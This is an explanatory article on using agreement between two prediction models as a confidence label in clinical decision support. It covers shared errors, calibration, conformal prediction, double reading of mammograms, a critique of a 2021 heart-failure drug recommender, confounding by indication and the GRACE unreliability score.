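# Agreement between two models as a confidence signal in clinical decision support

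## What an agreement gate is and why clinicians might need one

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient while they choose a diagnosis, a test or a treatment. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US medical device regulator, applies the term to drug-allergy alerts as well as to models that estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack. Some of these systems use an *agreement gate*, a rule that sets what the clinician sees by checking each prediction against a second, separately built model. If the two models give the same answer, the clinician sees the prediction with a high-confidence label. If they differ, the clinician sees a warning or a more cautious recommendation.

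In an invented case, a 67-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department coughing and short of breath, and her doctor has to decide whether to start antibiotics for pneumonia. The hospital's software runs a *primary model*, the model whose prediction the system is built to deliver. Its *training data*, the past records it learned from, come from one group of hospitals and pair each patient's symptoms and blood results with the diagnosis that doctors entered. The primary model predicts pneumonia. The software then runs a *second model*, which does the same task but learned from another hospital group's records.

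If the second model also predicts pneumonia, the screen shows "pneumonia, high confidence", and the doctor orders antibiotics. If the second model predicts "no pneumonia", the software withholds the high-confidence label and shows a *fallback recommendation*, which at this hospital is the standard guideline advice to get a chest X-ray before deciding. The doctor loses some time but learns that the prediction for this woman depends on whose records a model learned from.

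Two models can still agree on a wrong answer, which is called a *shared error*. Perhaps the woman has heart failure, and fluid in her lungs is making her breathless. If doctors in both hospital groups tended to code such patients as having pneumonia on arrival, and nobody corrected the records later, both models will have learned the same mistake. The gate then passes their wrong answer with a high-confidence label.

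Other terms describe how a gate behaves over many patients. *Coverage* is the share of patients for whom the gate gives a high-confidence prediction. If it does so for 800 out of 1,000 patients, coverage is 80%. A confidence label is *calibrated* if its stated reliability matches the observed share of correct predictions, so predictions labelled 95% reliable are correct about 95 times in 100. *Prevalence* is the share of patients in a setting who have the condition. Pneumonia is more prevalent among breathless people in an emergency department than among people at a routine check-up. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the patients or records a model was trained on and those it is used on, such as when a model trained on adults' records is used in a children's hospital.

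### Why a good average is not enough

A hospital may need an agreement gate even if its primary model is accurate. Accuracy is an average over patients who differ from one another, as *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models* (Myers, Ng and colleagues, 2020) points out. The paper's example is the Framingham score for heart disease, which has high accuracy overall but may underestimate early disease in some women.

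A second problem is that a model's positive answers are less likely to be right where the disease is rarer. A model that is right for 90% of patients with a disease and 90% of patients without it is 90% accurate at any prevalence. In a clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, it flags 180 of them along with 80 healthy people, so about 69% of its positive answers are right. Where only 10 in 1,000 have the disease, it flags 9 of them and 99 healthy people, so about 8% of its positive answers are right.

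A risk score can be accurate on average and still fail for some patients. Myers and colleagues looked for such patients using the GRACE score, which estimates the risk of death within six months of a heart attack or a related emergency. They built an alternative model from summary statistics of the score's training data, then ranked patients in a registry of more than 40,000 by how far the two models disagreed. *Toward Clinically Useful AI*, a plain-language account of the study, reports that the GRACE score did little better than random guessing for the 1% of patients with the most disagreement. For everyone else, it performed about as well as earlier publications had reported.

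That is encouraging for agreement gates, but Myers and colleagues also tried a "trust score", which checks a prediction against the most similar patients in the training data, and it did much worse. The 1% of GRACE patients with the lowest trust scores had about the same prediction error as the rest, and in a model of stroke risk, the patients with the lowest scores had *lower* errors than the others. So a disagreement may be a strong sign that a prediction is unreliable or no sign at all, depending on the comparison used.

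A doctor could simply look at the primary model's own probability, and many systems are designed for this. In *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (December 2024), Gray, Page and colleagues reviewed 130 systems in use or publicly available and found that 68 showed a probability with no information about its uncertainty. Only one team had tested how its system's "unsure" answers affected decisions. The usual performance test, reported for 96 of the systems, measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. It is little help here because a model can rank patients well while its probabilities are badly off.

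The probability may also be unstable. In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) refitted a simple heart disease model on 1,000 random resamplings of one dataset. Two patients had similar estimated risks, 55% and 65%, but the second patient's estimate varied about twice as much across the refits, with a standard deviation of 15.3 percentage points against 7.6. A doctor who saw only the two risk estimates could not tell that one was less stable.

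A small change in estimated risk can matter when a decision depends on a threshold. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The fitted model estimates his risk at 5.1%, but averaging over the plausible versions of that model gives 4.7%, which points to no biopsy. They add that estimates are least certain for people with characteristics that were rare in the training data. Using a second model is a crude way to reveal some of this hidden variation.

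### Other ways to decide when to trust a prediction

The cheapest alternative to building a second model is to keep one model and recalibrate its probabilities. The developer compares the predicted risks with actual outcomes in a sample of local patients, then adjusts the outputs until about 70% of patients given a 70% risk have the predicted outcome. The system can then withhold any prediction whose confidence falls below a threshold. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, cite comparisons in which more elaborate uncertainty methods did not consistently beat a single neural network's own confidence value. A second model costs money to build and maintain, so it ought to beat that baseline before anyone pays for it.

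*Conformal prediction* replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. The developer sets aside patients with known diagnoses, scores how badly the model's output fitted each true diagnosis, and finds the cutoff that, say, 90% of the scores fall within. For a new patient, the system lists every diagnosis whose score is within the cutoff. If the new patients resemble the set-aside ones, the list will contain the true diagnosis for at least 90% of them.

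The guarantee is real, but it too is only an average. Mehrtens and colleagues give the example of a skin clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black: a 90% guarantee could hold overall with 92% for white patients and 62% for black patients. In their own test on seven skin conditions, the sets contained the correct diagnosis more often than promised for ordinary moles and less often than promised for melanoma, the opposite of what safety requires. For a yes-or-no question, the only non-empty sets are "yes", "no" and "either", and a doctor can't do much with "either". The guarantee also failed on tissue images from hospitals outside the training data, until the team recalibrated on 1,000 images from the new sites. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that clinicians and regulators may easily overlook this dependence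 on fresh or large calibration samples.

Detectors of unusual inputs address a different failure. Without screening, a diagnostic system will produce a probability even for an image that has nothing to do with its task, a problem that *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) sets out to fix. A detector tries to stop such images before the system assesses them. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 methods and found that, oddly, most worked worse when the foreign object looked unlike the thing the model was built to examine. One common method was much better at spotting red ink than black ink on photographs of reddish skin lesions.

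*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that disagreement between models can't be relied on to detect unfamiliar inputs, at least in ensembles, which are groups of models that learn the same task and pool their answers. As training data grow, an ensemble gets worse at telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Two models can agree about a patient unlike any in their training data, so an agreement gate may still need a separate detector to screen inputs first.

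Recalibration and conformal prediction both correct the primary model's output using averages over a calibration sample. Clinicians might also need an agreement gate because a second model, trained on different data, adds evidence from another set of patients to the assessment of each case.

### The comparison with double reading

Breast screening has long used a similar rule with people in place of models. In England, the NHS guidance *Breast screening*, updated in September 2024, requires two readers to examine every mammogram. If they disagree about calling a woman back for more tests, the case normally goes to arbitration by a third reader or a small panel. Services can hide the first reader's opinion from the second, because a second reader who follows the first adds little.

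*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that, across 99,013 screens with blinded readers, the second reader raised the number of cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 women, while the share of women recalled rose from 3.0% to 3.6%.

*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) reports on 487,118 women in Norway whose mammograms were scored independently by two radiologists. For 23% of the cancers found at screening, only one of the two had flagged the images. Interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds, occurred in about 1.7 per 1,000 women when both radiologists had scored the images as normal, and in about 3.9 per 1,000 when at least one had been suspicious but a joint review dismissed the suspicion. Agreement therefore carried information,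 but 735 of the 911 interval cancers (81%) were still in women whose images both radiologists had scored as normal, because that group was so much larger. Many of these were not reading mistakes, since reviewers who go back to the earlier images can see signs of only 20–25% of interval cancers.

Arbitration can also settle a disagreement wrongly. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with an AI tool for 45,602 past screens and had human readers arbitrate. Arbitrations rose by 53%. The arbitrators overruled 93 of the AI tool's correct recalls, and in 80 of those women the cancer was found only later, between screening rounds or at the next one.

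Two radiologists share textbooks and probably some blind spots, but they have learned from different patients, whereas the two models in an agreement gate may have learned from the same records. The alternative model in the GRACE study was deliberately trained on the same records as the original model, which suited its purpose because a disagreement showed that the data were too thin to support a firm prediction. But agreement between such models can't expose an error in the records. If the records list heart failure as pneumonia, any model that learns from them is liable to repeat the mistake. Training the models on records from different hospitals offers some protection, though less if the hospitals' doctors have the same coding habits.

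### The four outcomes

Each prediction that goes through an agreement gate has one of four outcomes. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 patients and a primary model that is right for 880 of them. The second model is built from different records in one column and is nearly a copy of the primary model in the other.

| Outcome | What the clinician sees | Different records | Near copy |
|---|---|---|---|
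| Agree and right | A correct prediction with a high-confidence label | 760 | 870 |
| Agree and wrong (shared error) | A wrong prediction with a high-confidence label | 40 | 112 |
| Disagree, primary right (false alarm) | A fallback or warning, though the prediction was right | 120 | 10 |
| Disagree, primary wrong | A fallback or warning in place of a wrong prediction | 80 | 8 |

With different records, coverage is 80% and accuracy under agreement, the share of agreed predictions that are right, is 95%. However, 120 of the warnings, more than half, are false alarms. The near copy looks better on a dashboard because its coverage is 98% and it rarely gives a warning. But its agreed predictions are right only 89% of the time, compared with 88% for the primary model alone, and it labels 112 of the primary model's 120 mistakes as high-confidence.

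The gate's safety depends on the agree-and-wrong cell. A false alarm takes time and may lead to an unnecessary test, and a bad fallback can do harm, but in both cases the doctor has a reason to look again. When both models make the same error, their agreement discourages a second look. The woman with heart failure gets antibiotics, and the label makes it less likely that anyone will ask why she isn't improving.

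This cell is also the hardest to measure. Software can log every disagreement automatically, but a shared error looks the same as a shared correct prediction until someone finds out what was wrong with the patient. The Norwegian researchers could count the cancers that followed two normal readings because a national registry recorded later diagnoses. A hospital with an agreement gate has to arrange that follow-up itself and include patients for whom the models agreed.

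## The 2021 heart-failure recommender: two models, one confidence label

An agreement gate can also check a recommended treatment. *Medical recommender systems based on continuous-valued logic and multi-criteria decision operators* (Diaz Ochoa, Csiszár and Schimper, 2021) describes software that suggests a drug for a patient with heart failure and labels the suggestion high-confidence if a second model suggests the same drug. The article gives enough detail to work out that the second model adds very little.

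Treatments are harder to check than diagnoses. Later tests could show whether the woman in the pneumonia example had pneumonia. With a treatment, the record shows which drug the doctor chose and how the patient did, but not how the same patient would have done on another drug.

### How the system works

The team started with a public database of heart-failure patients from Pakistan. It provided ten inputs per patient, including age, sex, several blood results and the *ejection fraction*, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. To protect privacy, they fitted regression models to these records and drew synthetic patients from the models. They put the error of the synthetic data at about 1%. Synthetic patients can't add information about heart failure that the original records lacked, however closely they resemble the originals.

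The team added the drug labels from a separate source, assigning them by each patient's type of heart failure according to published findings about what such patients usually receive. Those findings came from *Heart failure therapy in diabetic patients* (Edelmann, Wachter and colleagues, 2011), which covered 3,304 patients in Germany and divided them into two types by whether their ejection fraction was below 50%. Among patients with a reduced ejection fraction, about 90% took an ACE inhibitor or a closely related drug, and about 90% took a beta-blocker.

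If those shares are right, at least 80% of that group took both, so for most of them the two drugs weren't alternatives. But the recommender predicts a single "treatment key", which the article describes as an ACE inhibitor, aspirin or a beta-blocker, depending on the type of heart failure. Edelmann and colleagues don't report how many patients took aspirin.

The team then trained one model on all the patients (the *all-patients model*) and another only on patients with good outcomes (the *good-outcome model*). The abstract defines a good outcome as survival with a long treatment time, while the methods section mentions only survival. The difference could matter because, according to the paper, a short treatment time may just mean that the patient joined recently. A filter on treatment time would exclude some patients who were doing fine.

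Both models are neural networks whose middle layers have fixed weights that make them behave like the logical operations AND and OR. Training adjusts only the outer layers. This design was intended to be easier for doctors to follow than an ordinary network. It left 116 adjustable parameters, compared with 293 in the comparison network, but raised the training error from 25.46% to 29.79%.

For a new patient, the software runs both models and compares their answers. If they match, the screen shows the treatment with a confidence value of 1; otherwise, the value is 0 and the doctor sees a warning. The abstract makes the stronger claim that therapies on which both models agree are "optimal".

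### What the second model changes

The article numbers its two models inconsistently. In the abstract, model 1 is the good-outcome model and model 2 is the all-patients model, but the results section reverses the numbers. The results section also states the rule for a mismatch, which is to show model 2's recommendation with a warning. Under that section's numbering, model 2 is the good-outcome model. A programmer who rebuilt the system using the abstract's numbering would show the all-patients model's recommendation instead.

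The article also describes two different displays for low confidence. One shows the good-outcome model's recommendation with a warning. The other, in the description of the dashboard, shows both models' recommendations.

Under the first display, the all-patients model never affects which treatment the doctor sees. With two possible treatments, A and B, there are only four cases.

| Good-outcome model | All-patients model | Treatment shown | Label |
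|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | High confidence |
| A | B | A | Low confidence |
| B | B | B | High confidence |
| B | A | B | Low confidence |

The first and third columns are identical because the treatment shown is always the good-outcome model's. If the models agree, their predictions are the same, and if they differ, the rule selects the good-outcome model's. This holds for any number of treatments. The good-outcome model is therefore the primary model, the all-patients model is the second model, and the "fallback" is the primary model's prediction.

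The displayed advice is therefore exactly as accurate as it would be without the second model. The gate can help patients only if its warnings lead doctors to make better decisions. The value of those warnings depends on whether predictions are more likely to be wrong when the models disagree.

Showing both recommendations when the models disagree gives the second model some influence, because the doctor sees an alternative. But nothing on the screen helps the doctor choose between them, and if only two treatments are possible, showing both rules neither out.

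### What the reported accuracy implies about agreement

To judge the label, a hospital would want to know how often the two models agreed and how often they were right when they did. The article's main text reports neither figure. It gives results for a single network on test data: an accuracy of 63.49%, a *precision* of 64.14% and a *recall* of 98.43%. Precision is the share of patients given a particular label for whom that label was correct. Recall is the share of patients who should get the label and do. (The abstract gives an accuracy of about 75% and the conclusion a training accuracy of 72%, but the test figure is the relevant one for new patients.)

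We can infer more from these three numbers if we assume that they describe one yes-or-no label and that accuracy is the share of all test patients whose label was right. Suppose there are 1,000 test patients, *n* of whom should get treatment A.

- From the recall, the model correctly names A for 0.9843*n* patients.
- From the precision, it names A for 0.9843*n* ÷ 0.6414 = 1.5346*n* patients in total, so it wrongly names A for 0.5503*n*.
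- That leaves 1,000 − *n* − 0.5503*n* patients for whom it correctly names the other treatment.
- Adding the two kinds of correct answer gives 1,000 − 0.5660*n*, which must equal 634.9. So *n* is about 645.

The network then names A for 1.5346 × 645 patients, or about 990 out of 1,000. The 10 patients for whom it names the other treatment should all have had A, so it is never right about the other treatment. A program that named A for everyone would have scored 64.5%, slightly better than the network.

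Now suppose the second model also recommends A for all but about 1% of patients. The two models can then disagree on at most about 2% of patients, so they must agree on at least about 98%, regardless of which treatment each patient should have had.

That also limits how informative the high-confidence label can be. Without the gate, the primary model is right for 635 of the 1,000 patients, or 63.5%. If the gate removes 20 patients and all 20 predictions were wrong, accuracy under agreement rises to 635 ÷ 980, or 64.8%. If all 20 were correct, it falls to 615 ÷ 980, or 62.8%. The second model then adds about as little information as the near copy in the earlier table.

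The calculation depends on assumptions that there is some reason to doubt. The article's table of variables lists the treatment key as binary, but the key's description names three drugs. If the network chose among three, the precision and recall may be averages over several labels, and the arithmetic wouldn't apply. The definition of accuracy is also uncertain. The article defines it using "the frequency of true positives". If the calculation left out patients correctly given the other treatment, the three published figures would fit together equally well however many such patients there were, and 99% would be only an upper limit. A table of predictions against labels would resolve these doubts.

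The low accuracy is odd because the network's inputs include the ejection fraction, which normally defines the type of heart failure, and the team assigned the drug labels by type. A network that had learned this rule should score far above 63%. The team suggests that the quality of the database may be the cause and expects better results from real hospital records. Even then, accuracy would only measure how often the network matches the recorded treatment, and a patient may do badly on that treatment.

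### What a model learns from patients who did well

Training only on patients who did well is meant to address that last problem, because the model should then learn the treatments that worked. The paper describes the result as potentially "the best advice from the best physicians around".

What such a model actually learns is how common each treatment is among patients who did well. By Bayes' rule,

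P(treatment | patient, good outcome) ∝ P(good outcome | treatment, patient) × P(treatment | patient).

The left side is the good-outcome model's estimate for a patient with particular characteristics. The first term on the right is how well similar patients do on the treatment, which is what a doctor wants to know. The second term is how often doctors already prescribe it. The model can therefore rank a popular treatment first either because it works or because doctors prescribe it often.

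In a hypothetical group of 100 patients who look alike in the records, doctors gave drug A to 70 and drug B to 30.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 70 | 30 |
| Patients who did well | 40 | 27 |
| Share of patients on the drug who did well | 57% | 90% |
| All-patients model's estimate | 70% | 30% |
| Good-outcome model's estimate | 60% | 40% |

The all-patients model recommends A because 70 of the 100 patients received it. The good-outcome model is trained only on the 67 patients who did well, and it also recommends A because 40 of them took it. The models agree, so the doctor sees "drug A, high confidence", although patients on B did much better.

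No result for drug B could have changed the recommendation. Even if all 30 patients on B had done well, A would still have had more successes, with 40. The good-outcome model would have switched only if fewer than 27 of the 70 patients on A had done well, a success rate below 39%. The two models agree largely because both give weight to the same prescribing habits.

Machine-learning researchers use the same kind of filter to train game-playing programs and language models, and Russo (2026) works out its effect in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. In his simplest example, a program chooses equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. After filtering for successes, it chooses the better option 50.5% of the time. Its success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%, which is only 1% of the gain it would get by always choosing the better option.

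Russo proves that this caution is general. To a first approximation, the filter gives the largest improvement of any policy within a certain distance of existing behaviour, and the distance measure heavily penalises a shift towards previously rare options, such as a new drug that few doctors prescribe. However, exact filtering can't make the success rate worse.

But that guarantee applies to a policy that chooses each option as often as the filtered data do. In the example, that policy would give A to 60% of patients and B to 40%. If the success rates reflect what the drugs really do, about 70 in 100 patients would do well, up from 67. A recommender that always shows the most likely treatment would instead recommend A to everybody, and the agreement gate would label that advice high-confidence. If doctors followed it, only about 57 in 100 patients would do well, fewer than before the hospital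 installed the software.

The 2021 system has a further problem because its drug labels came from the literature. If the type of heart failure alone determined the label, all patients with the same ejection fraction would have the same label whether or not they survived, so their survival couldn't show anything about the drug. The good-outcome term in the formula would then favour no treatment, and both models would be estimating the same thing from overlapping records, because the full group includes every patient in the good-outcome group. Any disagreement between the models would come from sampling and training, and wouldn't show which drug works better.

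### When doctors give different drugs to sicker patients

Real prescribing records would fix the problem with the labels, but they wouldn't show that B is the better drug in the example. The patients on A may have been sicker in some way the records don't capture. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a 2026 primer, explains that this problem, *confounding by indication*, occurs when the reason for prescribing a drug, such as the severity of the disease, is related to the outcome.

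Drug A could still be better with the same totals. Suppose 20 of the patients on A had mild disease and all of them did well, while 50 had severe disease and 20 of those did well. Among the patients on B, suppose 27 had mild disease and 26 did well, while 3 had severe disease and one did well. The totals are still 40 out of 70 and 27 out of 30, but A has better results in both mild disease (100% against 96%) and severe disease (40% against 33%). Drug B looked better only because doctors gave it mostly to people who were likely to recover anyway.

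The example shows that two models can agree on A with high confidence without either of them having compared the drugs. It doesn't show that the doctor should prescribe B. A fair comparison needs the drugs' success rates and some reason to think that the drugs were given to similar patients.

This is a serious difficulty for heart failure in particular. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure*, used British health records to study beta-blockers in patients with a reduced ejection fraction. Randomised trials had already shown that the drugs reduce deaths (relative risk about 0.69). But in the records, patients who started a beta-blocker were more likely to die within two years than those who didn't (ratio 1.13).

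The researchers tried four ways of adjusting for differences between the patients, including a deep-learning method that used each patient's full earlier record. The adjusted ratios ranged from 1.03 to 1.18, so none of the methods recovered the benefit. The same methods came close to the true answer in simulated data when the records contained every factor that influenced both prescribing and survival. This suggests the main problem was missing information about the patients, which a more sophisticated model can't fix by itself.

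Keeping only the survivors in those records would make beta-blockers less common in the training data, so the recommender would be less likely to suggest a drug that saves lives. It might still recommend beta-blockers if enough doctors prescribed them, but only because the drug's popularity outweighed the misleading signal about its effect.

Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, propose a more direct approach, which treats the choice of treatment as a causal question and estimates how much better or worse a patient with given characteristics would do on one treatment than on the other. One simple method is to fit a separate outcome model to the patients on each treatment, then compare the two predictions for the new patient. In the invented example, this means comparing 57% with 90%, so the number of patients on each drug affects the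 comparison's precision but doesn't count in favour of the more widely used drug.

They then calculate a range around the estimated difference that allows for limited data and an assumed amount of hidden confounding. If the whole range favours one treatment, the system recommends it. If the range includes both benefit and harm, the system can withhold a recommendation, which means the data don't establish which treatment is better for this patient. In the 2021 system, a mismatch means only that the most common treatment among survivors differs from the most common treatment overall, or that one of the models has misestimated which treatment is most common.

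Gutman and colleagues tested their approach on patients hospitalised with acute heart failure who developed kidney injury, for whom doctors must decide how aggressively to use diuretics. Their results suggest that the recommendations could improve outcomes over current practice. But the method still needs an assumption about hidden differences between patients that the data cannot verify, and the beta-blocker results show how badly that assumption can fail. If the assumed amount of confounding is too small, the system will give confident recommendations when it should defer.

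### What the authors claimed for it

Diaz Ochoa and colleagues presented their recommender as a proof of concept, so it would be unfair to judge it as a finished product. Much of the article is about making neural networks easier to interpret and protecting patients' privacy. They acknowledged that the public data were of lower quality than real health records. They also wrote that the physician would always make the final decision, and the dashboard lets doctors give feedback on the recommendations.

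The researchers planned a trial on electronic health records to measure accuracy and precision again and then compare the model with physicians working without it. They also recognised that the system's recommendations, which are stored in its database, could affect later versions of the model. The planned comparison would test the recommendations. To test the confidence label, the trial would also need to report results separately for patients on whom the models agreed and disagreed, and to use outcome measures that don't simply score the model on how closely it matches current practice.

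Diaz Ochoa and Mustafa later used a graph neural network, a type of model that learns from the links between items, to predict medical procedures from patients' diagnoses (*Graph neural network modelling as a potentially effective method*, 2022).

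## Choosing a second model that makes different mistakes

For yes-or-no predictions, an agreement gate can catch the primary model's error only if the second model is right about that patient. The heart-failure recommender's second model was trained on a set of records that included all of the primary model's, so the two were likely to be wrong about the same patients. An experiment from the 1980s suggests that having a different team build the second model separately isn't enough to prevent shared errors.

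By 1986, engineers were already using agreement gates for software. Swedish State Railways controlled signals around Gothenburg with two separately written programs, and the lights turned red if the results differed. The method assumes that programs written independently will fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, with 27 students at universities in Virginia and California. Each student worked from the same specification to write a program that decided whether radar reflections came from a threatening object. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project, put each program through 200 acceptance tests, and then ran all 27 on a million more.

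Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Based on their individual failure rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests if the failures had been unrelated. One program from Virginia failed on 71 tests, and one from California also failed on all of them.

Some students made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as zero.

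Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one small program and that the method might still work elsewhere. Some of the method's proponents attacked the paper anyway, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The same concern applies to clinical models because some patients, like some radar inputs, are hard for everyone. Heart failure that looks like pneumonia may mislead any model that sees only the patient's symptoms and blood results.

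### Too weak or too similar

A second model can also be too different from the primary model. For yes-or-no predictions, the gate exposes each primary-model error that the second model doesn't share, and raises a false alarm for each second-model error that the primary model doesn't share. The table counts both for the 1,000 invented patients from the first section, 120 of whom the primary model gets wrong, and adds a coin toss as a third candidate for the second model.

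| Second model | Its own errors | Shared errors | Primary-model errors exposed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 500 | 60 | 60 | 440 |
| Model from different records | 160 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Near copy | 122 | 112 | 8 | 10 |

A useful second model has to be accurate as well as different from the primary model. The coin's mistakes are unrelated to the primary model's, but it agrees with 440 correct predictions and 60 wrong ones, so accuracy when the two agree is 88%, the same as the primary model achieves alone.

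Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial products that detect bleeding in the brain on 3,902 emergency scans from a Swedish hospital, in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*. The best product, made by Aidoc, was wrong on 56 scans, and the weakest was wrong on 173. These two products tended to raise false alarms over different structures. The weakest wrongly flagged 110 structures, of which 85 were a normal membrane between the halves of the brain or a nearby vein channel, compared with 7 of Aidoc's 39.

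If a hospital used the weakest product to check Aidoc's, and the two never erred on the same scan, the gate would flag all 56 of Aidoc's errors and raise 173 false alarms, so three in four warnings would be false. Any overlap in their errors would increase the share of false warnings. If the weakest product shared all 56 errors, the gate would flag none of them and still raise 117 false alarms.

Accuracy and difference can conflict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models made more correlated errors. But a model can be both accurate and different from the others. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) compared how 18 public models grouped chest X-rays by similarity, and found that three models developed for medical images were among both the four least typical and the four most accurate. A developer who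 picks a second model because it resembles the others may miss a better one.

### Six ways to make the second model differ

A developer can train the second model on different patients, use a different method or different inputs, or have it predict a different outcome. Each change can expose some errors but will leave others hidden.

| Change to the second model | Primary-model errors it can expose | What it leaves hidden |
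|---|---|---|
| Separate patients from the same database | Predictions that depend on which patients happened to be in the training data | Wrong labels, missing variables and biased recording |
| An overlapping resample of the same patients | The same kind, but less fully because the samples share patients | The same problems |
| Another algorithm | Errors from the primary model's assumptions, such as risk rising steadily with age | The same problems |
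| Other features (inputs) | Errors from a faulty or misleading input that the second model doesn't use | Wrong labels, and facts that neither set of inputs contains |
| Another hospital's data | Errors from one hospital's equipment, patients or coding habits | Habits and gaps that the hospitals share |
| Another target outcome | Errors in how staff recorded the primary model's outcome | Gaps in the inputs, and errors common to both outcomes |

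The first three changes keep the same records, so they can't reveal problems in those records. Splitting the database would not expose the miscoded heart failure in the pneumonia example, and a better algorithm may learn that mistake more accurately. If the hospital never records whether patients smoke, neither model can take smoking into account. If doctors order a certain blood test only for people who already look ill, both models may treat the order itself as a sign of disease.

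### How far models from the same records differ

Within those limits, the disagreements can still be large. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, predicted death within 30 days of a heart attack from eight inputs, including age and blood pressure. They used bootstrapping, which draws a new sample of the same size from the original patients and allows repeats. Each sample includes about 63% of the original patients, so any two samples share many patients. They fitted a model to every sample and compared the predictions for each patient.

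With 500 patients, of whom 35 had died, a person whose original estimate was 20% had estimates ranging from about 0% to 80% across the models. With all 40,830 patients, the range was 15% to 25%. The usual measure of ranking, the *c-statistic*, did not reveal the problem. It is the share of pairs of patients, one who died and one who survived, that the model ranks correctly. It was 0.82 for the small-sample model and 0.80 for the full-dataset model, and 95% of the small-sample refits scored between 0.77 and 0.82.

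A gate would have been useful for the 500-patient models. If doctors acted on risks of 10% or more, some patients with an estimated risk of 20% would have had a 15–20% chance of falling below that threshold in another model, and a second model would sometimes have revealed this. Training each model on a separate half of the patients would be a harder test of the prediction because no patient would influence both models. But it would leave only 250 patients for each model, and even 500 was too few by the team's own sample-size rule.

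Models trained on the same patients can still differ. Vereijken, Reps and colleagues (2026), in *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models*, used Dutch general-practice records to predict dementia, lung cancer and colorectal cancer. For each of four algorithms, they varied only the performance measure used to choose the model's settings, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. Using 15 measures with four algorithms and three diseases gave 180 models. Many had similar average performance, yet the same patient's estimated risk of colorectal cancer ranged from 1.5% to 51% across models from one algorithm.

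The team also turned the risks into yes-or-no answers, and the models mostly agreed with the reference model on more than 70% of patients. For lung cancer, 70% agreement would mean different answers for about 13,000 of the 43,342 test patients. Only 266 of the test patients developed lung cancer, so nearly all the disagreements would concern people who didn't. If those disagreements triggered warnings, some would stop a false positive from the primary model and the rest would be false alarms.

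Whether two models count as agreeing also depends on what the gate compares. One pair of lung cancer models gave noticeably different risk estimates but classified every patient the same way. A gate that compared yes-or-no classifications would have passed all of those predictions, while one that compared probabilities might have flagged some.

All this disagreement reflects noise, meaning the luck of the sample or the developer's arbitrary choices. It doesn't reveal bias, an error that the records build into every model. As the database grows, the disagreement shrinks, but the bias can remain. With 40,830 patients, Riley and colleagues' models nearly agreed. If the hospitals had consistently missed deaths after discharge, the models would have agreed just as closely on risks that were too low. Near-perfect agreement between models from one large database is therefore mostly a result of the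 database's size.

### The GRACE unreliability score

Because Myers and colleagues built their second model from summary statistics, a hospital can use their method without access to other patients' private records. For the GRACE score of death risk, it works as follows:

1. Divide the training patients into those who died and those who survived. There were 13,777 patients in total, and 7.5% died.
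2. For each group, calculate the average of every input and the *covariances*, which describe how the inputs vary together.
3. Treat each group as a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in several dimensions, and draw a million synthetic patients from it. Draw more until the results settle.
4. Calculate the GRACE risk of every synthetic patient and count how often each value occurs in each group.
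5. For a real patient whose GRACE risk is *ŷ*, divide the frequency of that value among the synthetic patients who died by its frequency among those who survived. Call the ratio *β*.

Bayes' rule then gives an alternative estimate of the patient's risk, where *π* is the share of all patients who died. The unreliability score, *U*, is the gap between the two estimates:

P(death | ŷ) = βπ ÷ (βπ + 1 − π)

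U = | P(death | ŷ) − ŷ |

Suppose a patient's GRACE risk is 40%, a value four times as common among the synthetic patients who died as among those who survived. With *π* at 7.5%, the alternative estimate is 0.30 ÷ 1.225, or about 24%, so *U*, the difference between the two estimates, is about 0.16. The researchers advised caution when *U* was above 0.11, as it was for 1% of patients.

They tested the score on another 29,286 patients from the GRACE registry, which collected data from 94 hospitals in 14 countries. Among the 1% of patients whose predictions the score rated least reliable, more died than the GRACE model had predicted, and the prediction error was significantly higher than for everyone else. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted risk and what happened, adjusted for how common death was in each group. The GRACE model could also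 barely separate the patients in this 1% who died from those who survived.

The results for a model of in-hospital stroke were weaker. The most unreliable 1% again had worse discrimination, but their higher error wasn't statistically significant. Only 85 of the 16,618 patients in that dataset had a stroke, so the test had little statistical power.

A doctor can't tell from a high *U* which way the prediction is wrong, because the formula takes the absolute value of the gap. GRACE tended to overestimate the risk of death in the half of patients with less reliable predictions, but underestimated it in the top 1%.

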